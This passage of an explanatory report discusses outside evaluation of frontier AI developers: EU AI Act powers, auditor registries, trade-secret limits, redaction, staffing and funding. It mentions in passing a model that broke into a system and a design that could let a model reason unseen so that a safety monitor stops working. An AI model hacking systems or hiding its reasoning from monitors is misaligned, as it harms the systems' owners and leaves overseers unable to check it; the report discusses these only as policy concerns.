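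The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models. Appointed experts may still need the developer's help to understand what they find.

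Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of auditors make outside audits part of state policy. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but Gujarat's regulator had already certified the auditors who filed false reports under the old system. If developers choose and pay auditors from an approved list, the auditors still have a reason to please them.

### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors. For example, a full account of how a model broke into a system could show others how to do it. Anthropic also argues that details of its computing resources and training are commercially sensitive.

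These reasons justify limits on publication more than limits on what an evaluator may see. A trusted evaluator can read sensitive records and publish only its conclusions, which is how Anthropic describes its own arrangement. The evaluator could still leak information or be hacked, and the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Architecture details could matter to a safety assessment, for instance if a new design let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Withholding those details protects a trade secret but may keep the evaluator from learning why a monitor has stopped working.

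Broad redaction powers are harder to defend, because a developer can also use them to hide a security weakness or something embarrassing. Limiting redactions to narrow categories reduces this problem but does not remove it. A second evaluator could read the redacted passages and report whether they fit the permitted categories, much as back-checkers in Gujarat repeated a sample of measurements.

Outside oversight takes a lot of staff and time, which limits it even when a developer is willing. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Global Security Mag, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expects the METR researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up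 with internal documents.

The number of records supports him. If six people divided up the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched after the Hugging Face attack and spent ten minutes on each, they would need about two years. They could have AI systems do much of the reading, but they would then have to check those systems' work.

Someone would have to pay for more staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. If evaluators were paid by the developers they assess, they would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors of Gujarat's plants. Charging all large developers and paying evaluators from a central fund would avoid tying an evaluator's income to one company's approval. But if the developers jointly controlled the fund, evaluators would still have a reason not to offend the industry as a whole.
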